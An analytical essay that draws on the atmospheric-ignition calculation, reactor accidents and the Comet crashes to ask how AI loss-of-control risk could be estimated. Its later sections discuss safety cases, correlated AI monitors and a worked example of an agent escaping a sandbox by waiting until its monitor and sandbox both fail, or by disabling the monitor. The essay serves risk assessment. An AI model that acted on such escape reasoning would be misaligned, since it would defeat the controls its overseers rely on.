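At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller, a physicist who later helped create the hydrogen bomb, warned colleagues that a fission explosion might start fusion in the atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*, 2024). If the fusion heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction might spread around the planet. The oceans, which are full of hydrogen, were another worry.

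J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. According to Nautilus, Compton drove him to a lake so they could talk in secret. Compton later recalled being horrified. He said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity (Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division and was an authority on fusion, was much less worried. In a 1991 interview reproduced in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled that Teller had given the problem to Emil Konopinski, who showed that ignition was impossible. James Conant, a senior administrator, watched the project's first bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. The flash was so much longer and brighter than he had expected that he briefly thought the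 atmosphere had caught fire.

### Energy gained and energy lost

The best-known version of the calculation is LA-602, a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated August 1946, 13 months after the Trinity test. Some popular accounts, such as Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), instead date the published findings to about six months before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so LA-602 is only an approximate guide to what they knew before Trinity.

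A fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains more energy from burning than it loses. In very hot air, nitrogen nuclei would gain energy by fusing. They would also pass energy to the electrons around them, and fast electrons give off radiation when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it would escape and take its energy away. The physicists therefore compared the two rates at each temperature T:

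S(T) = energy lost to radiation per second / energy produced by fusion per second.

They called this ratio the safety factor. The reaction could sustain itself only if S fell below 1.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In the more pessimistic of their two calculations, they assumed any two nuclei that came close enough to touch would react, even at speeds where electrical repulsion should have kept them apart. They also assumed every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), although many would release less usable energy.

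Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The paper identified only one disquieting feature, that the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter. At around 10 MeV, or more than a hundred billion degrees, it was only about two.

No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. The particles produced by fusion would fly tens of metres before giving up their energy, so a small ball of hot air would lose most of that energy. The paper considered a ball 57 metres in radius. To heat it to 10 MeV, a fission bomb would have to burn about 1,500 tonnes of fuel with perfect efficiency and put all the energy into the air. Even if a bomb were big enough, light leaving the large fireball would repeatedly collide with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy. According to the paper, this would make a chain reaction in air impossible.

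They were less confident in their closing paragraphs, where they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they wanted more work on it. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory, ruled out a spreading reaction in either the air or the oceans. They calculated that igniting the sea would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the sea contains.

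In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first atomic test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller had a motive for saying this, since he wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, but it is a reasonable argument for expecting danger to be highest at the first attempt. But the safety factor fell as temperature rose, so a success with one bomb could not by itself show that a much larger one was safe.

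### Compton's "three in a million"

In many retellings, Compton said he would stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was greater than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. This account comes from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton and published it in 1959, 14 years after the test.

There are good reasons to doubt it. LA-602 gives only a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability. To turn that ratio into a chance of disaster, the physicists would have had to estimate how likely they were to be wrong by a factor of two or more, and no known document shows them doing so. Bethe also remembered the result as an impossibility rather than a small chance.

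The number has also changed in the retelling. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call the story apocryphal and give the figure as three in 100,000. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives it as one in three million, which is 90 times smaller.

At most, Buck's article is evidence of how much risk Compton remembered being willing to accept. Even that limit was not obviously cautious. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, worried in 1946 that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked very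 weak to an outsider.

### Castle Bravo and the wrong kind of lithium

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb had a yield of 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT, although its designers had predicted 4 to 8 megatons.

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make deuterium fuse with tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. At the 1942 meeting in Berkeley, Konopinski had suggested using tritium, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Castle Bravo made its own tritium during the explosion, from lithium in the fuel. The designers expected the lithium-6 to contribute but treated the lithium-7 as inert. But fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 and released more tritium, which then fused.

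Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Nielsen adds that more than a thousand people were seriously exposed to radiation. Nobody could undo this harm, but the test was a survivable loss because the designers lived to correct their model.

Nielsen is glad that the physicists were wrong about the lithium and right about the nitrogen. They may simply have been lucky. The yield was 2.5 times the 6 megatons at the middle of their predicted range, while the safety factor for the atmosphere was only about two at its narrowest. An error of the same size in the atmospheric calculation, in the dangerous direction, could have eliminated that margin.

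But this comparison understates how cautious the 1946 report was. The predicted yield of Castle Bravo was a best guess, whereas the nitrogen calculation assumed the worst at nearly every step. The size of the bomb needed for ignition also supported the report's conclusion, since 1,500 tonnes of completely burned fission fuel would release as much energy as about 1,900 Castle Bravos.

More worryingly, Castle Bravo's designers had left out a reaction that mattered, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could have done the same. Overestimating the reactions that are considered does not protect against one that is left out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had checked other reactions, including those between nitrogen and the hydrogen in steam, but their remark about a less simple mode of burning shows they knew their list might be incomplete.

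### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to make a general point about calculations of very small risks. When an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the answer is really the chance of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

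P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Here P(X | A) is the risk that the expert calculated, and P(X | not A) is the risk if the argument contains a serious flaw. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. She also thinks a disaster would be unlikely even then, again one in a thousand. The total is

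(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million, a thousand times the risk in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the expert refined the calculation and cut the risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. If somebody checked the argument and halved the chance of a flaw, the total would halve.

One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all scrutinized papers as closely as the top journals do. Retraction also catches only the worst and most visible mistakes.

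"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three ways an argument can fail. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model can leave something out, as when the predicted yield of Castle Bravo omitted the contribution of lithium-7. Or the calculation can contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

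One safety argument in particle physics really was flawed. Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion a year, partly by arguing that natural cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. Even in a universe where such disasters were common, anyone alive to consider the evidence would live on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

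One objection to Ord and colleagues is that a flaw in a risk calculation could just as well mean that the real risk is lower. They accept this for ordinary risks, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, the real risk could be much higher and only barely lower. Another objection is that their argument would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would do this, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause the disaster.

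The weakest part of their method is P(X | not A), which is usually a guess. If the reader in the example thought that a flawed argument left only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the total would be two in a billion instead of one in a million. A low value can be reasonable, as in the Brookhaven case, where the argument was flawed but its conclusion survived. The formula cannot establish how safe an experiment is, but it is a good reason to distrust extremely small probabilities, because nobody can be sure enough of having made no mistake to justify them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the example of a physicist who spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a later collider.

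Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail. LA-602 had something like this structure. If nitrogen had been more reactive than LA-602 assumed, the bomb would still have been too small to ignite the atmosphere, and a larger fireball would still have cooled by emitting light.

### No list of reactions for AI

The physicists could calculate a bound because they knew the relevant laws. They could list the nuclei in air, work out how much energy each reaction would release, and assume the highest plausible reaction rate. AI developers have no comparable theory. They cannot list every way a system might escape control, and no known law limits how good it could become at persuasion, hacking or planning.

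Developers can sometimes bound the risk from weak systems. If a model cannot complete any step of an attack even with help from skilled testers, its aims hardly matter. This argument fails once the model can complete the steps, and developers then need reasons to think that it won't try or that their restrictions will stop it. Researchers have proposed a structure for such a safety case, based on monitoring and restricting a powerful AI that might be working against its developers. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case of this kind.

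Nitrogen also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but developers can't assume the same of an AI that might have only one chance to take over.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different, but Hatz argues that finding out why a nuclear solution would not work for AI is itself a useful lesson. The ignition calculation, for example, shows how much people would need to understand about AI before they could offer the same kind of assurance.

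### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to try to calculate the risk anyway. In 2025 he and three students proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. He told reporters that companies could not just say "we feel good about it" and that "they have to calculate the percentage". PC Gamer reports that he also wants several companies to agree on a standard method, which would create political pressure to follow it.

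In the students' paper, Engels and colleagues had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in simple games, and measured how the results changed with the models' abilities. They then estimated that, across a fixed gap in ability, supervision would succeed between about 10% and 50% of the time, depending on the game. They hope that the same method, applied to realistic settings, could eventually estimate the real probability of losing control.

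PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's own result was a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. That is close to the failure rate in the worst games, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified and that the models were only role-playing deception, as instructed. A failure rate in such a game is poor evidence about an actual superintelligence.

Critics can fairly object that any such percentage would be falsely precise. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, there is no scientific way to calculate the odds that AI kills everyone, and people who quote odds of "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20% but called this a "wild guess" (Fortune). Engels and colleagues nevertheless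 list him among those who consider loss of control the default outcome.

Historical comparisons do not narrow the range much. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared advanced AI with various earlier developments. The resulting estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on the comparison.

Ord's formula makes the objection more exact. Suppose a company calculates a one-in-10,000 chance of losing control. Because the science is immature, an outsider might think the company's argument has a one-in-five chance of being flawed, and put the risk at one in ten if it is. The total risk is then about 2%, or 200 times the company's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the outsider's two guesses. The formula would probably also lower Tegmark's 90%, because when the calculated risk is that high, a flaw in the argument is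 more likely to mean that the true risk is lower.

Tegmark's proposal would still be useful if companies had to publish the argument as well as the percentage. Outsiders could then check for omissions like the lithium-7 one. Companies have an interest in a low estimate, and Ord and colleagues warn that people tend to build models that give them the answer they want. They suggest having one team try to assess the risk objectively and another try to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work.

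They also suggest testing a risk estimate on smaller and more common accidents. A company could predict how often its agents will try to leave a sandbox, then count the attempts. If it predicted one attempt in 10,000 runs and counted 50, it would know that its argument was wrong while there was still time to correct it. An accurate prediction would be weaker evidence that the argument was right, since the agents might be waiting for a better opportunity.

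## Nuclear reactors: accidents and numerical risk limits

Nuclear reactor designers, like the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere, have to estimate the chance of disasters they have never seen. The designers have a large advantage because pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for people to count the failures. Probabilistic risk assessment uses these counts to estimate the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of the parts and steps that lead to it.

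### From a power cut to a release of radiation

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so pumps must keep water flowing over it. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside electricity. Backup generators should start, and if they don't, staff have a few hours to restore power before the fuel overheats and melts. If it melts, a strong sealed building around the reactor, called the containment, should keep the radioactive material in. An event tree follows these steps in order and multiplies together the probabilities that each one fails. The numbers below are invented.

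| What goes wrong | Chance, given the steps before it | Frequency of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails | Once in 20 years | 1 in 20 a year |
| Backup generators fail | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 a year |
| Staff do not restore power in time, and the fuel melts | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| The containment leaks badly | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 a year |

A real study adds up the chances of many such sequences. Analysts often find the chance of each step by drawing a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. For example, the generators might fail because their batteries are flat or a worker left a switch in the wrong position.

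The multiplication is correct only if each chance is estimated given what has already happened. If the storm that cut off the power also flooded the generators, one in 100 is much too low. The total also leaves out any sequence that nobody has thought of, however likely it is.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

For decades most experts thought nobody could do this calculation for a whole reactor. American regulators instead listed the accidents they found credible and made designers show that a plant could survive each one. In the late 1940s a committee led by Edward Teller also proposed keeping people at a distance, which in miles was

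0.01 × √(reactor power in kilowatts).

A 250-megawatt reactor therefore needed five miles of empty land on every side. The rule was unworkable even at Hanford, a large, isolated weapons site, because the empty zones required around its reactors extended past the site boundary.

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes several failed attempts to quantify the risk. General Electric tried in 1953 and gave up, partly because its statisticians did not understand reactors and its engineers did not understand statistics. In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident somewhere between one in 100 million and one in ten million billion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, did not believe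 the contractor's estimate. Its staff traced much of the error to the difficulty of accounting for single causes that disable several parts at once.

In 1972 the commission began a much larger study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. More than 50 people worked on it for three years, and the final report, WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. By then the commission's head had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics replied that the odds at poker are known exactly, whereas Rasmussen's team was very unsure of its figures.

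The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, asked a group led by the physicist Hal Lewis to review the study. His group praised the method. But according to an NRC summary, the group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed the study had greatly understated the margins of error. Lewis repeated this on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* and added that he thought Rasmussen agreed. The study had also dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error, and had examined only two reactors. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary.

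Industry-funded researchers had reached similar conclusions about the uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, found that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high, and its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, argued that later risk assessments understated the risk because they assumed far fewer worker errors than plants experienced.

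On 28 March 1979, about two months after the NRC's withdrawal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Some pumps stopped, and a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from replacing them. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. Operators ignored containment temperature alarms and later shut down the main cooling pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

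Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks of this kind were a much bigger danger than people had thought, and that the huge pipe breaks designers had focused on were a smaller one. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits this finding with restoring the study's reputation. Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's review group, said 40 years later that the study had missed no important accident sequence.

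The study included a warning about small leaks more than three years before Three Mile Island. That is impressive, but a single accident cannot confirm an estimate of how often accidents happen. Three Mile Island vindicated the study's list of hazards, but it also showed that publishing such a list protects nobody until someone acts on it.

### The emergency button at Chernobyl

The designers of the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine knew about its most dangerous fault more than two years before the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, whereas the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did not know that lithium-7 would add to the explosion.

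The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first accepted the Soviet account, which put almost all the blame on the operators. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the agency's advisers gave much more weight to the reactor's design, after two Soviet commissions had re-examined the evidence.

The design had two serious faults. The first was that the reactor's power tended to rise when its cooling water boiled. The water absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, so when it turned to steam, more neutrons were free to cause reactions, and the added power boiled more water. Other effects normally outweighed this one, but not at low power with most of the control rods out of the core.

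The other fault was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to slow the reaction. Below the absorbing part of each rod hung a length of graphite. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came back down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the rod briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. A complete shutdown took 18 seconds. Later research found that if operators left the equivalent of only seven rods in the core, pressing the emergency button would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

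In 1975, eleven years before the Chernobyl accident, an accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, although experts who examined the accident understood that the reactor's design was responsible. The institute that provided scientific direction for these reactors called for an additional, faster shutdown system, but nobody had built one by 1986. Chernobyl's operators never learned what had really happened at Leningrad.

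In late 1983, engineers discovered the effect of the graphite while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other at Chernobyl, where it was the fourth reactor, which later exploded. The chief designer informed the other plants and said he would change the rods. He did not, and the plants did not adopt the limits he suggested on withdrawing rods. Apparently many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

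The operators had no good way to see those conditions either. The important quantity was the number of rods' worth of absorption left in the core. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and no alarm sounded when it was too low. The rules required at least 15 rods' worth. Operators thought this minimum was for spreading the power evenly, and did not know that going below it could cause the shutdown system to increase the reactor's power. They also could not use the detectors inside the core at low power.

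On the night of the accident, the operators were testing whether, as a safety measure, a turbine slowing down after a power cut could briefly keep the cooling pumps running. The plant should have finished this test before the reactor entered service in 1983. During the preparations, the reactor's power fell far below the planned level, and the operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts instead of 700. They went ahead with the test, with the equivalent of about eight control rods left in the core.

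The test began at 01:23:04. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that the power was rising too fast. Six seconds after that, instruments showed a pressure rise that indicated a burst fuel channel. The control rods would have needed another nine seconds to reach the bottom of the core.

Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. The IAEA experts thought the slowing pumps had probably contributed and the rods had probably been decisive. A critic replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the water flow had dropped by only 10% in 36 seconds and that the automatic controls had coped. If so, the emergency shutdown contributed even more than the experts thought. The experts did not excuse the operators, who had changed the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition.

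Wiener worried that people would not know when to use an off switch, but using one can also cause harm. When the operators at Chernobyl tried to shut down the reactor, the shutdown system probably destroyed it. People should not count a shutdown system as protection until they have tested it in the conditions in which they will need it, and those conditions may be too dangerous to create on purpose.

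### Backups that fail together

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors that were running shut down correctly, and backup generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami much higher than the plant's defences flooded the generators and the equipment that distributed their power. The fuel in three reactors melted over the following days.

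The event tree above can show what goes wrong in such a case. Its one-in-100 chance of losing the backup power could come from two generators that each fail one time in ten. Adding two more seems to cut the chance to one in 10,000. But suppose that one time in 1,000, whatever cuts the outside power also floods every generator. The true chance with four generators is then about eleven in 10,000, and it would stay above one in 1,000 even with a hundred. Putting one generator on a hill, out of the flood's reach, would reduce the risk much more than buying extra ones.

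This kind of accident was already known. Rasmussen's team had identified a complete loss of power as an important danger in 1975, and the American regulator issued a rule about it in 1988. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's nuclear regulatory system had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, in which people could follow the formal procedures without addressing serious problems.

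### Barriers, limits and the accident record

Reactor designers try to put several barriers between the fuel and the public. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, sealed pipes enclose the cooling water, and a containment structure encloses both. Engineers call this defence in depth. It allows for mistakes, because radioactive material escapes only if every barrier fails.

Chernobyl had no containment around the whole reactor, and the failure of one barrier could destroy the rest. The space around its core could withstand the steam from two burst fuel channels. If more burst at once, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne cover, which would tear open all the other channels as it moved.

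Regulators also set numerical limits. American regulators use rough benchmarks under which a reactor should suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation and a large early release of radiation no more than once in 100,000 years. British regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Under a common rule, an operator whose risk falls between such limits must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

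The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In that time, three accidents melted the cores of five reactors.

| Rate | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Accidents so far | Chance of at least this many if the rate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts, at about 1 in 20,000 (the Reactor Safety Study's estimate) | 1 | 3 | 8% |
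| Core damage, at 1 in 10,000 (American benchmark) | 2 | 3 | 32% |
| Large releases, at 1 in 100,000 (American benchmark) | 0.2 | 2 | 2% |

The record on core damage is close to the benchmark, but the record on large releases is about ten times worse. This shows that the reactors people built were less safe than such figures suggest. The American calculations may still have been right, because Rasmussen studied two American reactors, and the Soviet reactors did not meet even the Soviet Union's own safety rules. Counting lesser damage to the fuel, as at Leningrad in 1975 and in another Chernobyl reactor in 1982, would make the record worse.

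Three accidents are too few to show whether danger falls as a technology matures. The reactor that failed at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for three months, and the one at Chernobyl for just over two years, which fits the idea that the early period is the most dangerous. But the oldest reactor that melted down at Fukushima had been running for about 40 years.

### What nobody could restore

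About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl explosion. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, though most survived. Much of the land around the plant is still closed to residents. The main long-lived contaminant there, caesium-137, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about 40% of it remains 40 years after the accident. More than 150,000 people left their homes after the Fukushima accident, and the evacuation killed many frail and elderly people.

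The accidents also damaged public trust. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided after Fukushima to close its reactors early. Trust can return, but engineers cannot restore it by repairing equipment.

Still, the industry and humanity could survive these losses. Other reactors of the Chernobyl type were still running, and engineers could improve them. Within six weeks, Soviet officials announced that they would add fixed absorbers to the cores, double the minimum absorption to the equivalent of 30 rods, and stop operators from withdrawing rods completely. Later they installed a shutdown system that took 2.5 seconds instead of 18. The speed of the first changes suggests that much of the knowledge had been available before the accident.

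However, people do not automatically learn from the accidents they survive. The IAEA report notes that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, which included better training and a systematic review of operating experience. Hatz describes a study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex technology required a lot of trust because each side risked revealing secrets. AI companies face the same difficulty, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment showed.

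### Risk limits and safety cases for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of limit that could apply to AI developers. A compute threshold applies to any model whose training used more than a certain amount of computation. Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A capability threshold applies when a model can do something specific, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a successful biological attack by more than a given amount.

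They think risk thresholds are best in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them alone. They recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Someone, ideally a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then map the ways a model could cause harm, much as they would with a fault tree, and estimate which abilities would push the risk over that limit unless the developer added safeguards. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, and testers check each new model against them.

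One advantage of a numerical risk limit is that a company must set it before seeing the results, so it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The same limit can also apply to both hacking and biology, whereas companies that choose capability thresholds by intuition may tolerate far more danger in one field than in the other.

Koessler and colleagues also warn that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Nuclear history supports this worry. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission updated an earlier study of major accidents, hoping for reassurance. The estimated consequences were worse than in the earlier study, and the commission decided not to publish the update.

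Nuclear power and other dangerous industries also use structured arguments for safety, called safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reconsider what these arguments should rest on when the system is an advanced AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, as well as safe enough to release.

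A safety case for an AI model is harder to make before training than before release. A reactor designer can calculate a good deal about a plant before it is built, but an AI developer has no model to test before training and cannot predict exactly what it will be able to do. The safety case therefore has to rely on forecasts and on the strength of the restrictions around the training run. The safest course would be to assume that the model will be considerably more capable than forecast.

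Developers would also have to keep the safety case up to date. According to the design documents for the Chernobyl reactors, extra steam would reduce the reaction. Measurements at working reactors contradicted this, but nobody properly investigated the discrepancy, and the plants went on running. A safety case that a company writes once and never updates could fail in the same way.

Financial liability is a weaker safeguard. American law caps what nuclear operators must pay after an accident, and Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the harm itself. They still favor holding AI developers liable for damage that others do with poorly secured systems, as the law does with nuclear operators. That could make companies more careful about harms they would survive, but it would do less to prevent an existential catastrophe, because no court would be left to make them pay.

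### Can an event tree describe an AI system?

Probabilistic risk assessment depends on fairly stable failure rates. A pump that failed once in 1,000 starts last year will probably fail about as often next year. An AI model may behave quite differently when its instructions or tools change, and its successor may have abilities that nobody has measured. AI developers have one advantage over nuclear engineers, since they can run a model through a million simulated tasks without harming anyone. But the resulting failure rate applies only to conditions like those in the simulation.

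Independent barriers are also harder to arrange for AI. If a company uses several copies of one model to monitor another, the copies will tend to miss the same things, just as generators in the same basement all flood together. Different models trained on similar data may also share blind spots. In July, OpenAI's agents passed useful discoveries to one another, so hundreds of agents could soon use a weakness that one had found.

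The most serious difference is that an AI agent could look for a moment when its safeguards are down, which a reactor cannot do. Suppose an agent tries to escape in one run out of 1,000, its monitor misses an attempt one time in 100, and its sandbox has a usable hole one time in 100. If these events are independent, the agent escapes once in ten million runs. Now suppose the agent can tell when both the monitor and the sandbox are failing, and always tries to escape when they are. It then escapes once in 10,000 runs, a thousand times more often, even though neither safeguard has become less reliable. If the agent can also disable the monitor, the chance of escape is higher still.

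Security specialists use a version of the fault tree for intelligent opponents, called an attack tree, which lists the routes an attacker could take. A developer can use it to find, for example, that five routes all depend on the same password. The tree doesn't provide a reliable probability for each route, because a clever attacker chooses among them after seeing the defences.

Because of these problems, no claim that a very capable AI has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping can be trusted. The problems matter much less when the aim is to write down each step and find the weakest. The most useful thing Rasmussen's team did was to direct attention to small leaks, which would have been good advice even if every frequency in the report had been wrong by a factor of ten.

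An event tree for the July attack would include the step that failed on 27 June, when the on-call staff had to decide whether to stop the run. OpenAI could measure how reliable that step is with fairly few resources, by simulating escapes without telling the on-call staff and counting how often they stop the run in time.

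## Airliners: safety learned from crashes

Unlike nuclear reactors, airliners have had enough accidents to show whether they become safer with experience. Airlines now operate nearly 40 million flights a year, and a passenger is about 40 times less likely to die on a flight than around 1970. Much of this improvement came from finding out why aircraft crashed. This record is the strongest evidence for the view that AI will become safe through trial and error.

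### The Comet crashes of 1954

The de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, began carrying passengers for the British airline BOAC in May 1952. It flew above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. The air there is very thin, so the difference between the pressure inside and outside the cabin was about 50% greater than usual. Each flight stretched the cabin's metal skin slightly and then let it relax. A load that metal could easily bear once can crack it if repeated enough times. Engineers call this fatigue.

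De Havilland took care in testing the Comet's cabin. The rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its normal pressure difference without permanent damage, and the company tested to twice the normal difference. Both the company and the British authorities believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue. In 1953, when engineers had begun to worry about fatigue in cabins, the company repeatedly applied the normal pressure to a test section, which cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles. De Havilland expected a Comet to make 10,000 flights in its life, so the margin looked ample.

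On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC immediately and voluntarily suspended its Comet services. A committee from the airline, the maker and the certifying body listed everything that might have gone wrong and thought fire the most likely cause. It considered fatigue in the wings but trusted the cabin because of the 1953 test. Engineers then made changes to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested", as the certifying body's chairman put it, and the Comets returned to service on 23 March. On 8 April another broke up near Naples, after only 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people. BOAC grounded its Comets again, and this time the government withdrew the Comet's certificate.

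The British Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how investigators found the cause. They put a Comet that had made 1,230 flights into a tank of water and repeatedly pumped extra water into its cabin to simulate more flights. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and probably destroyed the evidence. After 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin split at the corner of a window. Meanwhile, the navy raised about 70% of the Elba aircraft from the seabed, and the wreckage showed fatigue at the corner of a window in the roof.

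The 1953 test was misleading because de Havilland had already used the same test section for high-pressure tests. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, that overload permanently changed the metal at the window corners, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet carrying passengers. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew this might happen but thought the margin was large enough to cover it. The company had also calculated only the average stress near the corners, about 28,000 pounds per square inch. The court concluded that the stress at the edge was probably above 40,000, in metal that broke at about 65,000.

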